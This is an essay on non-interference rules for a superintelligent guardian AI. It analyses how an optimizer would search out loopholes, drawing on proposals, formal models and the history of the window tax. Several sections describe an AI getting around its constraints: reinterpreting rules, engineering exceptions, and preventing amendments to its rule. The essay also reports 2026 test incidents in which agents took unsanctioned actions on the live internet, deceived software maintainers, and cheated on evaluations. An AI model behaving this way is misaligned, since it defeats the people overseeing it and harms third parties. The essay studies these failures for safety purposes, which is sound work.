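# Loophole search by a superintelligence bound by a non-interference rule

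## What a non-interference rule is and who has proposed one

A non-interference rule forbids an artificial intelligence to interfere with a particular group of people, a territory or a class of activities. Several writers on AI have proposed such rules as a way for humans to live alongside a superintelligence, which the physicist Max Tegmark, in *Life 3.0*, defines as general intelligence far beyond human level. The rules are attractive because nobody has to tell the machine what a good human life consists of, only to leave people alone. The worry is that a machine with some other aim would pursue it in every way the rule leaves open, and that a superintelligence would find ways the rule's writers never thought of.

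The guardian is the machine that has to obey the rule, and its protected domain is the people, land or activities it has to leave alone. The guardian also has its own aim, such as human welfare. It is an optimizer, meaning that it compares the available plans and carries out the one that achieves the most of that aim. Saying that a guardian "wants" something means only that its behaviour is goal-oriented in Tegmark's sense, more easily explained by its effect than by its cause, and makes no claim about feelings.

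Let V(p) be how much of the aim a plan p achieves. Without a rule, the guardian picks the plan with the highest V. A rule acts as a constraint, limiting the choice to the plans it permits. It does not change V, so a forbidden plan scores as high as it did before the rule came into force.

A loophole is an action that a rule as written permits but that the people who wrote it would have forbidden had they foreseen it. A commenter on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), a survey of work on a related idea, gives an example. An AI automates the whole economy, waits until people have lost the ability to run it themselves, and then stops maintaining the systems that keep them alive. Everyone dies, although the AI has intruded on nobody. The survey's author replied that if the AI had promised its support, withdrawing it would be a kind of theft, but this reply doesn't cover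 cases where the AI made no promise.

### Özkural's clause and prime directive

An early proposal comes from *Godseed* (2014) by the AI researcher Eray Özkural, who thinks most fears about AI are misplaced. He argues that predictions of catastrophe rely on many weak assumptions, for instance that an AI must be an autonomous agent and that it will improve itself explosively. He considers it too unlikely that all of them are true to take the predictions seriously. In his view, the simplest precaution is to avoid making AI fully autonomous.

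He nevertheless spends most of the paper on what a fully autonomous AI might aim at, and he trusts none of the eleven aims he considers. An AI that set out to preserve life and culture might kill a large part of humanity to heal the biosphere. One that maximized wisdom might torture people to measure how much pain they can tolerate. He concludes that any such principle can harm someone if a machine pursues it zealously enough. He considers the catastrophe very unlikely, but he accepts the mechanism behind the worry, and his constraints are a response to it.

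Some of these constraints are easy to state, such as confining the AI to a precise region of space and time or giving it a fixed budget of energy and matter. Özkural calls the "non-interference clause" harder to specify. He presents it as a generalization of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics and offers three versions of different strengths: the AI must avoid all physical interaction with any agent, physical damage to any agent, or any action that would shorten an agent's life. He also thinks that confining the AI to a region would not work without such a clause, since what the AI does inside the region could still affect the rest of the universe.

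The "prime directive", a name familiar from *Star Trek*, goes further and would bar the AI from interfering with the activities of any other intelligent agent. Özkural sketches a way to define this precisely using probabilistic independence. He thinks an AI bound only by this rule would be useless among other agents, so he would add social instincts, including an attachment to a human role model whose behaviour the AI imitates.

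Both rules cover every intelligent agent, human or not. This scope follows from Özkural's reasons for not building on human values. He holds that human preferences contradict one another too badly for anyone to make them coherent, that people in general are not good at ethics, and that a machine obedient to human wishes would soon serve the greedy. He wants a principle that a civilized extraterrestrial could accept too. A ban on interference is a natural candidate because it contains no reference to anyone's values. He attaches no exceptions to it. Read literally, his prime directive would forbid an AI to stop a massacre, because the killers are intelligent agents and the killing is one of their activities.

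### The night watchman

A second line of proposals starts from political philosophy. Robert Nozick made familiar the idea of the night-watchman state, a government that protects people from violence and theft, keeps its monopoly on force, and does nothing else. In August 2022 David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad who later directed a programme on safe AI at the British research agency ARIA, proposed an AI on this model. It would be a "singleton", meaning that no other power could rival it, and it would guarantee its citizens a basic level of security and stop there. Its citizens might include AIs as well as humans. With the watchman in place, he argued, everyone could safely have an AI of their own, because the watchman would keep these AIs from going to war. He also named the price, which is that a single failure of the watchman could be the last. (He wrote down an objective function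 for the machine as well, which scores it by its worst-protected citizen.)

Dalrymple used the AI researcher Andrew Critch's notion of a boundary to specify what the watchman should secure. Critch, quoted in the *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, describes a boundary as an "approximate causal separation of regions" in a physical or abstract space. Examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard and a national border, but not an arbitrary constraint or social norm. Boundaries seemed to offer a protected domain that a machine could locate by looking at cause and effect, without first learning what people care about.

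In January 2023 Dalrymple described defending existing beings' boundaries as a far less ambitious and idiosyncratic target than "human values". He conjectured that there is some set of features, intelligible to humans, such that humanity is very probably safe from extinction and comparable disasters if all of them stay near zero. His leading candidates for these features were boundary violations. Two people who wrote sympathetically about his plan, quoted in the same compilation, explained that a system that respects boundaries could keep people from dying of violence or pandemics, which reach them from outside. It probably could not keep them from dying of cancer, which takes place inside the boundary.

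Even so, the rule needs additions to handle consent and some necessities. Lakin and Dalrymple (2024), in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, discuss a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut out a tumour. An overzealous protector of boundaries would prevent the operation. Dalrymple hoped that Critch's work on "boundary protocols", which would let people consent to a crossing, could deal with such cases, but he did not see how to fill in the mathematics. He also agreed that some necessities, such as clean air and water, would need a separate specification. His stated goal was to formalize injunctions against harming people and disrespecting their autonomy and, more ambitiously, against excluding humans from cooperation.

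Dalrymple has since moved away from the outlook behind this plan. In Dalrymple and Alfour (2026), *Dialogue*, he says that recent language models seem to have grasped what goodness is, which makes building a well-behaved machine much easier than he had thought. Gabriel Alfour denies that any human or machine has done so. According to the show notes of The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), Dalrymple has left ARIA and now puts his hope in a coalition of well-behaved AIs, because he no longer expects the world to coordinate on the safe use of AI as his earlier architecture required. Readers who accept his new view of the models have less reason to settle for a bare rule, though the case for one remains open to those who doubt that view.

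The fullest description of a night-watchman artificial superintelligence (ASI) is in Neyman (2025), *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*. Neyman arrived at the idea independently and later learned that Dalrymple and Eric Drexler had similar ideas in 2022. He assumes that engineers know how to make an AI do what they intend, then asks what a leading power, or a coalition that includes the United States and China, should do with that ability while the world is still dangerous.

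His answer is a machine that keeps the peace between states. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the watchman would first tell Russia that the invasion would fail. If Russia went ahead, the watchman would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. It would also prevent genocide and large-scale bioterrorism, but it would leave one-off murders to ordinary police forces.

Neyman's reasons for keeping the machine's task so narrow are mainly political. Rival governments could agree on peace even though they could never agree on a full set of values. A machine that only keeps the peace would also leave open how humanity should eventually live, and give people time to think about it. Dalrymple, by contrast, wanted a small rule because he thought human values were too hard to load into a machine.

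### Which exceptions people want

Neyman's proposal is framed as a job description, but it can be restated as a prohibition with exceptions: leave everyone alone unless someone is about to invade a country, commit genocide or release a virus. The part beginning with "unless" is an exception clause, and the condition that lifts the rule is its trigger.

A job description is meant to be the machine's only aim, whereas a prohibition leaves room for other aims. Loopholes matter when the machine has such other aims. One commenter on Neyman's post doubts that a machine can be limited to the aim in its job description. In some experiments, training a model on one narrow behaviour changed its conduct much more widely, and the commenter argues that this suggests a well-behaved watchman would have many values besides watching. If so, even Neyman's machine would have aims other than its job.

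The most common exception concerns rival AIs, and it predates the night-watchman proposals. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes twelve futures from Tegmark's book, including one with a "Gatekeeper", a superintelligence that interferes as little as necessary to prevent the creation of another. The reason for the exception is that a second superintelligence under no such rule could overpower the guardian, or do to the protected domain whatever the guardian may not. In Conn's summary, technological progress is "forever stymied" as a result. Neyman hopes to avoid this by having the watchman improve itself, so that it can tolerate ever stronger AIs around it.

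Mass killing is the other usual exception, and the case for it is moral, since few people would want a guardian that could stop a genocide but stood by. There is less agreement on further exceptions. A commenter who had worked out a similar "Guardian AI" would have it intervene against rival AIs and probably self-replicating weapons, but expects a general duty to keep the peace to be much trickier. Neyman's own list also includes extortion in negotiations, premature claims to outer space and AI-enforced authoritarianism. Another commenter objects that most negotiation is underhanded in some sense. Neyman is also willing to add a clause permitting a Chinese invasion of Taiwan if China would not sign otherwise. Each entry on such a list gives the guardian another ground for intervening, and the later entries are vaguer than the early ones.

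None of these writers gives the finished text of a rule. Özkural leaves implementation to other work, Dalrymple lacked the mathematics of consent, and Neyman expects the great powers to work out the details with the help of AI. Since there are no exact clauses to test for failures, one can instead take a plausible version of the rule and examine how an optimizer would act under it.

### An invented case

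Suppose a guardian has a protected domain of one million residents and aims for them to live long. It has developed a treatment that would give each of them ten more years. The residents know about it and refuse it. The rule forbids the guardian to interfere with the residents, except to stop mass killing or the building of a rival AI.

If the guardian treated all 1,000,000 residents by force, it would gain 10 million life-years, or ten per resident, but the rule forbids this. The guardian bears the residents no ill will, and many people would endorse its aim, so malice can't explain whatever goes wrong. Each resident who ends up treated, by whatever means, adds ten life-years to the total the guardian is trying to increase.

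Whether a non-interference rule bans the forced injection depends on its wording. The strictest version of Özkural's clause bans all physical contact, including the injection, while the mildest bans only what would shorten a life and so allows it. Dalrymple's rule would ban the injection because the needle crosses the skin of someone who has not consented. A watchman on Neyman's model would have no role in anyone's medical decisions. Even if the rule covers force and the guardian obeys it to the letter, the guardian still has the 10 million life-years to gain and three ways around the rule.

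With permitted influence, the guardian gets the residents to ask for the treatment themselves, using means that the rule does not count as interference, such as conversation or a change in conditions outside the domain. With reinterpretation, it changes how "interfere" or "resident" is understood so that the ban no longer covers the same injection. With an engineered exception, it creates the threat of a mass killing or a rival AI, or lets such a threat grow, and gives the treatment while the rule is lifted.

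## Why a strong optimizer finds what a rule fails to forbid

We can better see why the guardian would look for a way around its rule if we write down the problem it is solving and separate the rule's wording from its intended meaning.

### The rule as a constraint

V(p) is, as before, the amount of the guardian's aim that a plan p achieves. An interference measure is a function that scores how much a plan interferes. Let W(p) be the measure in the written specification, the exact statement of the rule that the guardian tests its plans against. The guardian then has to

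maximize V(p), subject to W(p) = 0.

The rule's writers had a different measure in mind, M(p), which scores interference as they would judge it if they could examine every plan. They never wrote M down, and perhaps nobody could. A plan is a loophole when W(p) = 0 but M(p) > 0.

Even a tiny difference between W and M matters, because the guardian picks the permitted plan with the highest V. In the invented case the residents refuse the treatment, so most plans for treating them anyway are interference in the authors' sense. A permitted plan with a high V is therefore likely to be one that W has scored wrongly. If W is wrong about one plan in a million and that plan is worth 9 million life-years, the guardian will carry it out, but an inspector who tested the rule on a thousand random plans would almost certainly find nothing wrong.

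Economists and engineers measure the pressure on a constraint with a number called the Lagrange multiplier. Suppose the rule allowed a small amount of interference c, so that the condition became W(p) ≤ c. Let V*(c) be the best score the guardian could then reach. The multiplier λ is the rate at which V* rises as c rises from zero. If c counts forced treatments, λ is ten life-years per treatment.

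The multiplier is zero when a rule forbids nothing the guardian would otherwise do. A guardian that aimed to catalogue distant stars, and needed neither the residents nor their land, would have no reason to look for loopholes. The worry applies to aims that the protected domain obstructs. Human welfare is such an aim whenever people refuse something that would make them live longer.

The multiplier also helps explain why heavier penalties don't close loopholes. Suppose the rule penalizes each unit of interference instead of forbidding it. If the penalty is below ten life-years per forced treatment, the guardian treats everyone. Above ten, it stops. But a plan with W(p) = 0 incurs no penalty, so raising the penalty from eleven life-years to a million has no effect on that plan.

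### The nearest unblocked strategy

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem in his entry *Nearest unblocked strategy* for Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. When programmers block an optimizer's highest-scoring plan, the best remaining plan is often a close variant that the block doesn't cover, because whatever made the first plan score well is probably true of similar plans too.

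In his example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first it organizes files and tells jokes. Once it is capable enough to consider giving people heroin, the programmers add a penalty for that, and it turns to cocaine. They penalize every prohibited drug, and it starts planning research into a new one. They ban it from forcing any psychoactive drug on anyone, and it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, then to advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily. Each ban is a patch, an amendment that forbids one more class of unwanted action. After the last patch, the AI goes back to helping landladies with the garbage. It keeps growing more capable until nobody can edit it against its will, and then it notices that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

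In the quiet period after the last patch, the guardian AI behaves well because it has not yet thought of the next plan. Anyone judging it by its record cannot distinguish this from good behaviour under a complete rule.

Yudkowsky expects this pattern under three preconditions. First, the AI must choose plans by their results, or run some similar search, so that a variant can meet the same criterion as the blocked plan. Second, the domain must be so rich that no one can be sure of having described all the neighbouring plans. Third, the programmers must lack an exact definition of what they value in that domain, because if they had one, they could program it in and would need no patches.

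The problem does not arise in tic-tac-toe. If a program is built to avoid playing in the centre, its programmers can check all nine squares and confirm that no square outside the definition of "centre" serves the same purpose. Chess is too big to check this way, but chess programs don't need endless patches either, because the rules define a won position exactly.

A guardian that optimizes meets the first precondition, and a territory with a million residents surely meets the second. The third is open to dispute. Nobody can define human welfare exactly, but the people writing a non-interference rule do not have to. Dalrymple hoped that people could specify boundaries by cause and effect alone, and if he was right, the rule's writers could write M down and use it as W. Yudkowsky gives a reason for doubt. "Poisonous" seems simple because it is a single word, but the set of molecules it covers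 has an extremely complicated shape. The set of actions that "interfere" covers may be complicated in the same way.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on the entry, agrees that a maximizer with patches looks doomed. He therefore thinks it unlikely that anyone will build one, and he reads the argument as a case against giving an AI an explicitly defined goal at all. Yudkowsky replies that advanced agents will probably end up searching a rich space for a maximum of something, even if their designers had another architecture in mind. Their disagreement doesn't strengthen the case for a non-interference rule, because "pursue your aim, but don't interfere" describes a maximizer with a patch, which both men consider hopeless. Christiano's objection would help only if the guardian were a machine that does not search for loopholes.

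### Four plans and three patches

Suppose the guardian in the invented case can think of only four plans. It can treat the residents directly. It can release an airborne form of the treatment upwind of the border, which reaches 96% of them. It can run a broadcast campaign that persuades 70% of them to ask for the treatment, or it can do nothing. The people writing the rule start with a ban on direct treatment and add to it each time they see what the guardian does next.

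| What the rule forbids | Best permitted plan | Life-years gained |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Treat residents directly | 10.0 million |
| Direct treatment | Release the treatment upwind of the border | 9.6 million |
| Direct treatment and airborne releases | Broadcast campaign | 7.0 million |
| Direct treatment, airborne releases and campaigns | Do nothing | 0 |

Under the original ban, the guardian achieves 4% less than it could with no rule. The ban spares 40,000 residents, while the other 960,000 receive a treatment they had refused. The multiplier is still ten life-years, because permission for one forced treatment would let the guardian reach one of the people the release missed. But the total gain from abolishing the rule has dropped from 10 million life-years to 400,000. A guardian with a good loophole therefore has little reason to resist the rule, and the people who wrote the rule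 could easily mistake this for a sign that it was working.

A patch can also come too late. If the rule's writers learn about the airborne release from its effects, a patch the next morning doesn't help anyone who has already breathed the air. Patching works only if they foresee the plan, or if the guardian has to announce its plans and wait. Each patch also reduces what the guardian can achieve, by 2.6 million life-years for the ban on releases and 7.0 million for the ban on campaigns. So a guardian that could delay or prevent amendments would gain by doing so, and Yudkowsky's programmers could patch their AI only while it was too weak to stop them.

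The last row shows a gain of zero only because the guardian knew just four plans. If it thought of a fifth, worth perhaps 5 million life-years, that would become the best permitted plan. To keep the gain at zero, the rule would have to forbid every plan worth more than zero.

They may not want to ban all campaigns. Many people would accept a truthful campaign that left each resident free to decide, and would not consider it a loophole. A ban would also stop the guardian from warning residents about an approaching flood.

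### How likely it is that a loophole exists

A simple calculation makes it seem that a superintelligence is bound to find something. Take N plans, all of which the authors meant to forbid and all of which would beat the best plan they would accept. Suppose the written rule wrongly permits each plan with probability e, independently of the rest. The chance that it blocks all of them is (1 − e)^N, so the chance of at least one loophole is

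1 − (1 − e)^N.

With an error rate of one in a million, the chance of at least one error is 63% for a million plans and above 99.99% for ten million. Bringing it below 1% for a million plans would require an error rate of about one in a hundred million.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, however, because the authors apply the same few sentences to every plan and their mistakes come in groups. If they forgot about airborne substances, the rule permits every airborne release, whatever the weather or the hour. If they remembered, it blocks them all. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* has an example that shows how much depends on the level at which someone writes the ban. The programmers of a cleaning robot forbid it to break white vases, then blue ones, then red ones, when a single ban on breaking vases would have dealt with all of them. (Whether the robot could learn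 the general ban from the particular ones is a further question.)

Grouping plans this way lowers the chance of a loophole for a given error rate. Suppose the million plans fall into 100 kinds, and the rule permits either all or none of the plans of each kind. If the error rate is one in a million for each kind, the chance of any loophole is only about one in 10,000. The chance can therefore be below 63%, and a guardian that thinks of a million variations on the same idea is no more likely to find a loophole than one that thinks of a single version.

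However, one in a million is an implausibly low rate for overlooking a whole kind of plan. If the rule's drafters miss each kind with probability 1%, independently, the chance of at least one loophole among 100 kinds is back at 63%. If they miss 5%, it is 99.4%. These figures are not forecasts, because nobody has measured this rate for rules about interference. But they suggest that a superintelligence's speed in working through variants matters little compared with its ability to come up with kinds of plan that no human has imagined. The drafters are likely to omit those kinds unless they word the ban broadly enough to cover things they could not have had in mind.

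*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) states a general version of the argument but takes no position on whether it is correct. One premise is that restrictions on a sufficiently powerful agent fail by default. The agent might act through people and organizations, build tools or successors that the restrictions do not cover, dismantle whatever physically enforces them, or do something nobody foresaw. Dismantling the enforcement would be sabotage, but the other methods could be loopholes in a rule that names only the guardian and the actions its drafters thought of.

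Kovarik and his co-authors then ask what a formal model would need in order to test such an argument. For instance, it could not include notions like "harm" as ready-made labels, and for a rigorous answer experts would have to be able to prove which plans in the model were nearly the best. The researchers suspect that a model rich enough to meet the first requirement will be too complicated to meet the second. If so, current science could not detect the danger even if it were real. By this standard, the calculation above is weak evidence about any actual rule, because it starts from a list of plans already sorted into those the rule's writers meant to forbid and those they did not.

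### What happens to whatever the aim leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about the harm an optimizer does to things its objective omits. The paper describes the world by L attributes, and a person's utility rises with every one of them. A robot acts for this person, but its objective mentions only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The attributes compete for resources, so beyond some point the robot can raise one only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a floor below which it cannot fall.

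They prove that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective is at its lowest possible value in that state. Suppose one of them were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that its objective does include, and get a better score, so the state could not have been final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. The best outcome for the designers gives each attribute a value of 5, for a total of 20. If we simplify the example so that no attribute can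 fall below zero, the system ends up with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of about 14.1. In the original version, attributes can fall below zero, and utility rises for a while, levels off and then becomes negative, whichever two attributes the designers include.

A second theorem gives the conditions under which the damage has no limit. Suppose that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Then the robot will eventually reduce the person's utility below any given level, however low, as long as some missing attribute has a low enough minimum.

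The attribute in the guardian's objective is length of life, and the missing ones might include privacy, self-government and a say over one's own body. A perfect non-interference rule corresponds to a remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider, in which the robot must keep every missing attribute at its starting value. They show that, with a suitable objective, every gain in the robot's score is then also a gain for the person. They add that this is hard to impose because the missing attributes are presumably many and unknown. If the rule protects all but one of them, the reasoning behind the first theorem still applies to that one, because the guardian can keep trading it for life-years.

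Their other remedy, which resembles patching, is for the person to replace the robot's objective at regular intervals, each time including the attributes that matter most at that moment. This guarantees improvement, up to a point, if the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and does not obstruct the replacements. If the robot may be wasteful, the person cannot guarantee a better result than switching it off at once and gaining nothing. A guardian that could treat a million people overnight would act too fast for the guarantee to apply.

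All of this depends on attributes competing with one another. The residents' right to elect a mayor may use up nothing the guardian needs, in which case the guardian has no reason to interfere with it. But their refusal of the treatment directly blocks the guardian's aim. The theorems also concern a robot that optimizes forever, and they don't estimate how soon the losses begin. The model fails Kovarik's test too, because its attributes are ready-made labels for what people value.

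### Windows and warships

People often respond to rules in the way Yudkowsky describes, and old tax records let us count how many did. From 1696 to 1851 England taxed houses by their number of windows. Between 1747 and 1757 this tax exempted houses with nine windows or fewer but charged a house with ten sixpence for every window, so the tenth window cost the occupant five shillings. The rate per window rose again at 15 and at 20.

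Oates and Schwab (2015), in *The Window Tax*, collected records of 496 houses from those years, most of them in the market town of Ludlow. They found that 43% of the houses were just below a threshold. Exactly nine windows were found in 18.8% of the houses, while 4.2% had eight and 4.2% had ten. Another 17.7% had fourteen windows and only 1.6% had fifteen, while 6.5% had nineteen and 1.0% had twenty.

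In 1761 Parliament patched the rule by extending the tax to houses with eight or nine windows. Among 170 houses from the next few years, 27.4% had exactly seven windows and 2.9% had eight. In the earlier sample, only 3.0% had seven. The later houses were in Wiltshire and Hampshire, so local building habits might explain part of the change, but they can hardly explain such a sharp peak at seven. In 1766 Parliament extended the tax to seven-window houses, and their number in England and Wales then dropped by nearly two-thirds, according to the historian M. Dorothy George, whom Oates and Schwab quote.

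Parliament also tried heavy penalties. Some owners had been blocking up windows before the assessor came and reopening them afterwards. From 1747, they faced a fine of 20 shillings for each window they reopened without notice, at least twenty times the tax on the window. Oates and Schwab think the new law reduced evasion considerably. But it did not affect owners who bricked up a window for good or built a house with nine windows, and the peaks in the records date from after the fine took effect.

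Even so, fewer than half of the houses in the first sample were just below a threshold. People like daylight, and householders who wanted to keep a tenth window could pay for it. A guardian that gains nothing unless it finds a gap in the rule has a stronger reason to look for one than these householders did.

There is less evidence from machines of that era. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat used a program called Eurisko to design fleets for a tournament of the science-fiction game *Traveller*, in which each player had a trillion credits to spend on warships. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, Eurisko arrived at its fleet after weeks of experiment and some 10,000 simulated battles. Eric Drexler, in a passage reproduced in *Professor Lenat and EURISKO's Winning Fleet*, recounts that the fleet looked absurd to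 the other players and won every round of the 1981 national tournament. The organizers changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat and Eurisko won again with a different fleet.

It is unclear how much Eurisko contributed to this. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%, but *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* suggests that even 40% is too high, and that the program may have been mainly a tool for tedious calculations. An unexpected fleet also does not clearly violate the organizers' intent, since wargame players are supposed to look for winning designs. The case shows at most that changing the rules after one win did not stop a person with a search program from finding another winning fleet.

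### AI agents that went beyond their instructions in 2026

The AI agents of 2026 are much better documented. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models could break into simulated computer networks and retrieve hidden data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs by seven models. The models had internet access, and their developers' filters against cyber misuse were switched off. In 112 runs, or 92%, AISI identified no action outside the scope of the test. In the other ten, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and deceived its maintainers. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

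Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These percentages are less reliable than they look because the runs influenced each other. One agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used, and AISI traces most of the actions to a single sustained effort.

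OpenAI (2026) reports that the agents' prompt listed the networks they could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but did not explain how they could use the internet. AISI had meant them to use it to download tools. The testers' instructions therefore differed from their intentions, as W differs from M, and some agents did things that the instructions didn't forbid but the testers didn't intend. AISI lists this omission as a contributing cause and explains that it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior".

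In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. Its position was then similar to that of a guardian whose best acceptable plan achieves nothing. The faulty prompt cannot fully explain the behavior, because agents in other runs exceeded the scope even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

Some incidents of the same period had little to do with loopholes. OpenAI also reports that a model attacked a real website during a test run by Irregular, a firm that tests OpenAI's models. The testers had told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected, and the fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain. The model seems to have mistaken the site for part of the exercise.

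The AISI case shows that current systems sometimes pursue an assigned task in ways their operators did not foresee and would have forbidden, without being told to deceive. It is weaker evidence about a guardian, because a prompt influences an agent without strictly binding it, whereas the guardian is assumed never to take an action with W(p) above zero. AISI is also unsure when the agents understood that they were dealing with the real world.

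AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* provides some evidence on whether more capable models do this more often. AISI counted a model as cheating if it went outside the scope of a task or broke an explicit rule to take a shortcut. Every model it examined cheated in some runs, but the rate showed no clear trend with capability, and AISI concludes that training methods have a large influence. This makes it hard to predict how often a superintelligence would cheat by extrapolating from today's models. It doesn't refute the argument about optimizers, which concerns how good a loophole a system finds once it is searching. AISI expects more capable models to find methods that are harder to detect and do more damage, even if they cheat no more often.

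Some models considered in their written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then took it. When asked afterwards, models called their cheating wrong less than half the time. AISI says cheating had already significantly compromised an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models.

Results for OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, show how much such rates depend on the test. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as significantly less likely than Sol to take unauthorized or destructive actions. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found about half as many signs of more severe misbehaviour in Astra as in Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes another OpenAI result, in which Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the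 time and Astra 0%.

AISI (2026) found the opposite in its simulations, where Astra attacked software suppliers without authorization more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Socket points out that OpenAI's system card for Astra also describes independent evaluations in which the model attempted such attacks in simulation and created fake identities. OpenAI acknowledges that its results are limited by a model's awareness of being tested. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* treats some of the apparent improvement as a possible warning sign. People certifying a guardian would face a worse version of this problem, since they could test it only on the kinds of plan they had thought of.

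## Five definitions of interference and what each one misses

The writer of a non-interference rule must choose W, the measure that determines which plans the guardian may carry out. AI research, computer security, political philosophy and international law offer at least five candidates. A measure can fail by giving a harmful act a score of zero, which leaves a loophole, or by giving a harmless act a score above zero, which forbids it. The second error is also serious, because if the rule blocks flood warnings, people will soon ask for an exception, and a guardian can exploit exceptions.

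### Physical contact and statistical dependence

If interference means touch, the strictest version of Özkural's clause forbids the injection but permits the airborne release, because the guardian's machines stay miles away from anyone. It also forbids the guardian to catch a falling child. The drafters could extend the ban to anything the guardian emits, including light, sound and heat, but then the guardian would break the rule by having a roof that the residents can see. There is no natural physical boundary between these two definitions.

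Özkural's prime directive replaces contact with probability. The AI would learn which of its actions disturb another agent by seeking a "directional probabilistic independence" between itself and that agent's causal surroundings. He gives no formula. The simplest would be

I(G; X) = 0,

where G is what the guardian does, X is what happens to a resident, and I is their mutual information, the number of bits an observer learns about one by finding out the other. It is zero exactly when the two are statistically independent.

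Suppose the guardian treats a resident with probability q, and she gets her ten extra years only if it does. When q is 50%, G and X share one bit, the maximum. When q is 99%, they share about 0.08 bits. When the guardian is certain to treat her, they share nothing, because an observer who already knew it would treat her learns nothing from seeing it do so. A guardian that always treats everyone therefore satisfies the formula.

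Özkural's word "directional" suggests that he meant causation, not correlation. A causal version would require the probabilities of what happens to the resident to be the same when the guardian acts as they would have been had it done nothing. This version correctly counts the guardian that always treats as interfering. But it also forbids the guardian from publishing the orbit of an approaching asteroid, since astronomers in the protected domain would then behave differently. It also depends heavily on which hypothetical course of events is used to represent the guardian doing nothing.

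### Noninterference between users of a computer

Computer scientists already have an exact concept called noninterference. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced it in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), for machines whose users have different security clearances. Suppose a general and a clerk share a computer. The general does not interfere with the clerk if the clerk would see exactly the same output after someone deleted all the general's commands and ran the machine again. In symbols, for every sequence of commands w,

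output to clerk(w) = output to clerk(purge(w)),

where purge(w) is the same sequence without the general's commands. The purpose is secrecy. If nothing the general does alters what the clerk sees, the clerk can't work out the general's secrets from it.

If we put the guardian in the general's place and the residents in the clerk's, the rule becomes that nothing the residents observe may depend on what the guardian does. This is much harder to get around than a ban on contact. A resident who lives ten years longer observes events she would otherwise have missed, so the injection, the airborne release and the broadcast campaign all fail the test. However, a flood warning also fails, and so does a satellite that adds one faint light to the night sky. The test does not take the size of an effect into account, so the light violates the rule as much as the injection does.

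The definition also permits surveillance, because it restricts influence in only one direction. The guardian may read every letter and medical record in the domain as long as this changes nothing the residents observe. The drafters could impose the same condition in reverse, so that nothing the guardian observes depends on the residents. But then the guardian could not find out that someone in the domain was planning a mass killing, and the exception for mass killing would be useless.

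The definition is also harder to apply to a territory than to a computer. A computer accepts a known list of commands, so it is clear what to delete. A guardian, however, might have installed automatic dispensers in the waterworks before the rule came into force. Deleting only its later commands leaves the dispensers running, so the residents observe the same thing either way and the test finds no interference. McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, found the treatment of causal factors in such models "very tricky" and concluded that it requires counting programs as explicit inputs to the system. For the guardian, this would make the dispensers' program one of the things to delete. The drafters would still have to decide how far back to go, since a guardian that had operated for decades might have influenced most of what the residents use.

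### Critch's boundaries

Noninterference doesn't distinguish between knocking on someone's door and stabbing them. Andrew Critch's theory of boundaries does, because under that theory it matters how an influence gets in.

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, divides the state of the world at each moment into four parts. The viscera, V, are the inside of a living system. The system's boundary has an active part, A, which the viscera mostly control, and a passive part, P, which the environment mostly controls. A is roughly the system's actions, and P is roughly its perceptions. Everything else is the environment, E. For a resident, V would include her brain and blood, A would include the movements of her hands and mouth, and P would include the state of her eyes and ears. The boundary must approximately separate V from E, and the boundary and viscera together must make decisions that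 keep this arrangement in existence.

Critch measures leaks in the boundary with conditional mutual information. I(X; Y | Z) is how much Y reveals about X to someone who already knows Z. The infiltration into a living system is

Infil = Agg I((V, A) at t+1 ; E at t | (V, A, P) at t),

where Agg combines the values for all moments, for instance by taking their average or maximum. Infiltration is zero if the environment can't help anyone predict the resident's next internal state and actions, once they know her present internal state, actions and perceptions. Exfiltration is the counterpart in the other direction:

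Exfil = Agg I((P, E) at t+1 ; V at t | (A, P, E) at t).

*Agent membranes and causal distance* (Lakin, 2024) links low exfiltration to privacy and the absence of mind-reading. A rule that limited both infiltration and exfiltration would therefore cover at least some of the surveillance that noninterference permits.

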